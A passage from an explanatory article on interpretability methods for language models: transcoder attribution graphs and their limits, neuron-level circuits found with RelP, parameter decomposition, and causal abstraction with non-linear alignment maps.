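The 18-layer replacement model, without the error terms and with attention running normally, matched the original's most likely next token on only 50% of test prompts. These prompts were fairly hard, because the researchers kept only those that the original got right with less than 80% confidence.

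Adding the error terms restores the original output, but the graph does not show what causes them. In one graph, 61% of the influence on the output came from paths that started at the prompt's tokens, compared with 37% when each layer had its own transcoder. The rest started at error terms. For a malware request written in scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes at the scrambled tokens were error terms, so the researchers could not trace why Haiku refused.

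Training the substitute also takes a lot of compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimate about 210 hours on an H100 GPU for a transcoder with 2 million features on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, and 3,844 hours for one with 5 million features on the 9-billion-parameter version.

Freezing attention also leaves out why the model attends to a particular token. When Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally", the graph traces the answer to the earlier "Sally". It does not show that the model attends to that word because it followed "Aunt". For a multiple-choice question about when World War II ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to the "B" in the list of options, but does not show how the model identified 1945 as correct.

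An attention score is a product of a query and a key, so explaining it requires contributions from pairs of features. With about 100 active features at each of two positions, one head's score involves about 10,000 pairs. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, a 2025 follow-up by several of the same researchers, takes this approach.

### Do the graphs predict interventions?

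The restated model can match the original on one prompt and still respond differently to a change. To test this, Ameisen and colleagues ablated features in the 18-layer model and measured how much later features changed. Over 20 prompts, the rank correlation between the influence in the graph and the measured change was 0.72, so the graphs are a fairly good guide to which effects are large. But the test used only the order of the effects, without their signs, so it doesn't show whether the contributions predict the size of a joint effect.

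In a stricter test, Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in both models and compared the responses. One layer later, the responses pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means identical directions. The normalised squared error was about 0.4. The responses diverged considerably more over later layers, particularly in size. They suspect that the frozen normalisation scales cause this, since the original model can rescale its residual stream after a change.

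Both tests also kept attention patterns fixed in the original model, so neither measures the errors caused by freezing attention. With attention fixed, an intervention is almost certain to confirm a direct edge between two features, because the edge is a linear effect of known weights. The tests are mainly informative about whether changes continue along a path of several edges as predicted.

The case studies test the graphs more loosely. The researchers usually changed groups of related features and chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect. They often had to set features to negative multiples of their normal values, because setting them to zero changed the output too little. These tests support the broad paths in the graphs more than the exact sizes of the contributions.

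### Tracing the model's own neurons

Tracing the original neurons avoids reconstruction error. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this with RelP, the relevance-patching method described earlier. RelP leaves the forward pass unchanged. In the backward pass, it holds the normalisation scales and attention weights constant, and replaces each activation function with multiplication by a constant equal to the function's output divided by its input on the given prompt.

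Unlike a transcoder graph, this approach also removes the non-linearity of the units. A Swish activation function with an input of 1 has an output of 0.73, so the method replaces the function with multiplication by 0.73. This is exact for the original prompt. But if a change moves the input to −1, multiplying by 0.73 gives a fall in output of 1.46, while the true fall is 1.00.

Arora and colleagues used the scores to select circuits, then tested them in the original model. The task was subject–verb agreement in Llama-3.1-8B, with prompts such as "The athlete that the managers like". About 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 MLP neurons were enough for almost perfect results on two tests. Replacing all the others with their average activations preserved the behaviour, while replacing only those 200 nearly abolished it.

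For comparison, Arora and colleagues built circuits from the features of sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite an activation as a combination of a few learned features. Researchers had generally believed that neurons could not give circuits this small. Arora and colleagues attribute much of the gap in size to the choice of neurons. Earlier comparisons had used the coordinates of an MLP layer's output, whereas the activations inside the layer gave circuits about 100 times smaller. The activation function acts on each inner neuron separately, which gives these coordinates a special role in the computation that the output coordinates lack. Switching from Integrated Gradients to RelP closed the remaining gap and took one backward pass instead of ten.

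Subject–verb agreement is a favourable case for additive scores. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that noising and denoising ranked the heads of GPT-2 small almost identically on this task. Arora and colleagues also studied a harder task, naming the capital of the state that contains a given city. They found small groups of neurons for individual steps, such as identifying the city's state, and changed the model's output by altering these neurons.

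A small circuit is not always easy to understand. Ameisen and colleagues found that both kinds of transcoder scored clearly higher than neurons on automated ratings of interpretability. They selected neurons by activity, not by estimated effect on the output, so the two findings are compatible. Using neurons avoids reconstruction error, but transcoder features may be easier to label.

### Splitting the weights

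Parameter decomposition divides the model's weights instead of its activations. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each weight matrix W as a sum of simple pieces plus a small remainder Δ:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ.

Each piece of the weight matrix W measures how far its input points along one direction, v, and writes that amount along another direction, u. The pieces' contributions to Wx therefore add exactly for any input x. The original activation functions, attention and normalisation steps remain between the matrices.

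There are endless ways to divide a matrix like this, so training looks for one in which few pieces matter on any given prompt. An auxiliary network gives each piece an importance between 0 and 1 at each token. Training penalises any change in the model's output when the unimportant pieces are weakened or removed, in any combination. The researchers can't test every combination, so they test random ones and use an optimiser to find others that change the output as much as possible.

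This is a strong condition, because if no combination of removals changed the output, the removed pieces would have no separate effects and no interactions among themselves on that prompt. But meeting it would not show how the important pieces combine.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They obtained about 10,000 usable pieces, of which an average of 205 mattered at each token. Scaling every piece by its importance raised the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.99, which the original model had reached after 9.4% of its training compute. The condition also held only approximately. The KL divergence from the original output was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for the most damaging combination, and 40.2 after 320 steps.

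The researchers then looked for the pieces that make the model predict "her" after "The princess lost", which it does with a probability of 0.586. They selected one set with the adversarial test and a smaller set without it. The table gives the probability of "her" with each set.

| Pieces kept | All others removed | Others weakened at random | Others weakened to do most damage |
|---|---|---|---|
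| 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |
| 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |

The six pieces form two paths. One carries information about gender from "princess", and the other uses "lost" to promote a pronoun. These paths can produce the answer on their own, but other pieces also affect it in the full model. Some of those favour different words, and others suppress those words. "Her" remains the top prediction when all the other pieces are removed, but not when only the suppressing ones are.

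This failure can occur even when the pieces do not interact. If two of the omitted pieces added +5 and −5 to a logit, removing both would leave the logit unchanged and removing only one would shift it by 5, even though their effects add.

### What the attributions between pieces mean

To draw a graph, Bushnaq and colleagues score the influence of one piece on another as

gradient × activation of the source × importance of the source.

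The score covers only direct effects because the gradient is blocked through all other pieces. Some paths are linear apart from normalisation, such as those into queries, keys, values and the first matrix of an MLP layer. But a path into the second matrix of an MLP layer passes through the neurons' activation functions, and a path into a head's output matrix passes through attention. On these paths the gradient is only a local slope, which can misstate the effect when the activation functions or attention saturate.

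Bushnaq and colleagues state that these scores measure how strongly one piece influences another and do not describe the function relating them. Nobody could calculate the model's output from the graph alone. A transcoder graph is more informative because its contributions and thresholds together determine each feature's activation on the prompt.

A more basic objection to splitting weights into separate mechanisms is that pieces feeding the same ReLU neuron cannot work independently. Each piece changes how much the others must contribute to reach the threshold, so the effect of each weight depends on the others even though the weights themselves add.

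Superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, causes difficulty even without a ReLU. Suppose three features lie along directions 120 degrees apart in a plane, and a matrix multiplies everything in the plane by 5. If each feature had a piece that multiplied it by 5 on its own, the three pieces would sum to a matrix that multiplies everything by 7.5. Scaling the pieces down by a third makes the sum correct, but each piece then passes on its own feature at only two thirds of full strength, and the other two pieces supply the rest. Bushnaq and colleagues' method might keep such a matrix as a shared mechanism, because removing one feature's piece also affects the other features.

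They suggest that interactions may be manageable in practice, because if two unrelated computations in the same layer interacted strongly, each would disturb the other's results, and training should discourage this. As a preliminary check, they measured how often two pieces were important together and wrote to the same neurons. Most pairs scored low. The exceptions were mostly pairs within groups of related pieces and pairs involving a few pieces that overlapped with nearly all the others. They call the measure crude, and it does not show how much any interaction affects the output.

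### Making the explanation non-linear instead

All these methods try to find parts whose contributions add. One could instead accept that a network stores information in a non-linear form and use a non-linear function to translate between its activations and the variables of a simpler algorithm.

Causal abstraction provides a test of such a translation. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if changing one of the algorithm's variables has the same effect as changing the corresponding part of the network. For example, an algorithm might check whether a equals b and whether c equals d, then answer "true" if the two results agree. On the input (1, 1, 0, 5) the results differ, so the answer is "false". Replacing the first result with its value on (4, 0, 2, 2) makes both results false, and the answer becomes "true". The test on the network is:

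1. Run it on both inputs and save the activations of one layer.
2. Apply an invertible function, the alignment map, to both sets of activations.
3. In the first set, replace the coordinates assigned to the variable "a equals b" with those from the second.
4. Apply the inverse of the map and run the rest of the network.
5. Check whether the network now answers "true".

Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps that give the algorithm's answer. Distributed alignment search usually restricts the map to linear functions, which means assuming that the network stores each variable in its own set of directions.

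Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without this restriction a perfect map exists between any network and any algorithm, under assumptions they consider reasonable. Two of the assumptions are that different inputs produce different activations in the hidden layers, and that for every possible output some activations in those layers produce it. Their definition also requires the network and the algorithm to give the same answers when nobody intervenes.

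These assumptions allow the map to carry out the algorithm itself, even if the network never computed the algorithm's variables. If every input produces distinct activations, a sufficiently flexible map can identify the input from them and compute the value each variable should have. After a swap, the map's inverse can produce activations that lead to the required answer.

Sutter and colleagues trained such maps to match the algorithm's answers. On the equality task, non-linear maps reached over 80% accuracy even in networks with random weights. Earlier work with linear maps had found the first layer easier to align with the algorithm than later layers, but this pattern disappeared with more flexible maps.

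They repeated the test on the IOI task with language models from the Pythia family. Non-linear maps reached 100% accuracy on models with random weights, and also aligned the algorithm with the smallest trained models, which cannot do the task. A perfect score in these cases can't be evidence that the model contains the algorithm.

As training progressed, simpler maps became sufficient for a perfect score on IOI. The simplicity of a successful map may therefore be better evidence than its accuracy, but Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow. The theorem does not apply if the map must be linear, but a linear map can mislead in another way. Makelov and colleagues found that patching along a single direction can work by activating a pathway that the network doesn't normally use.
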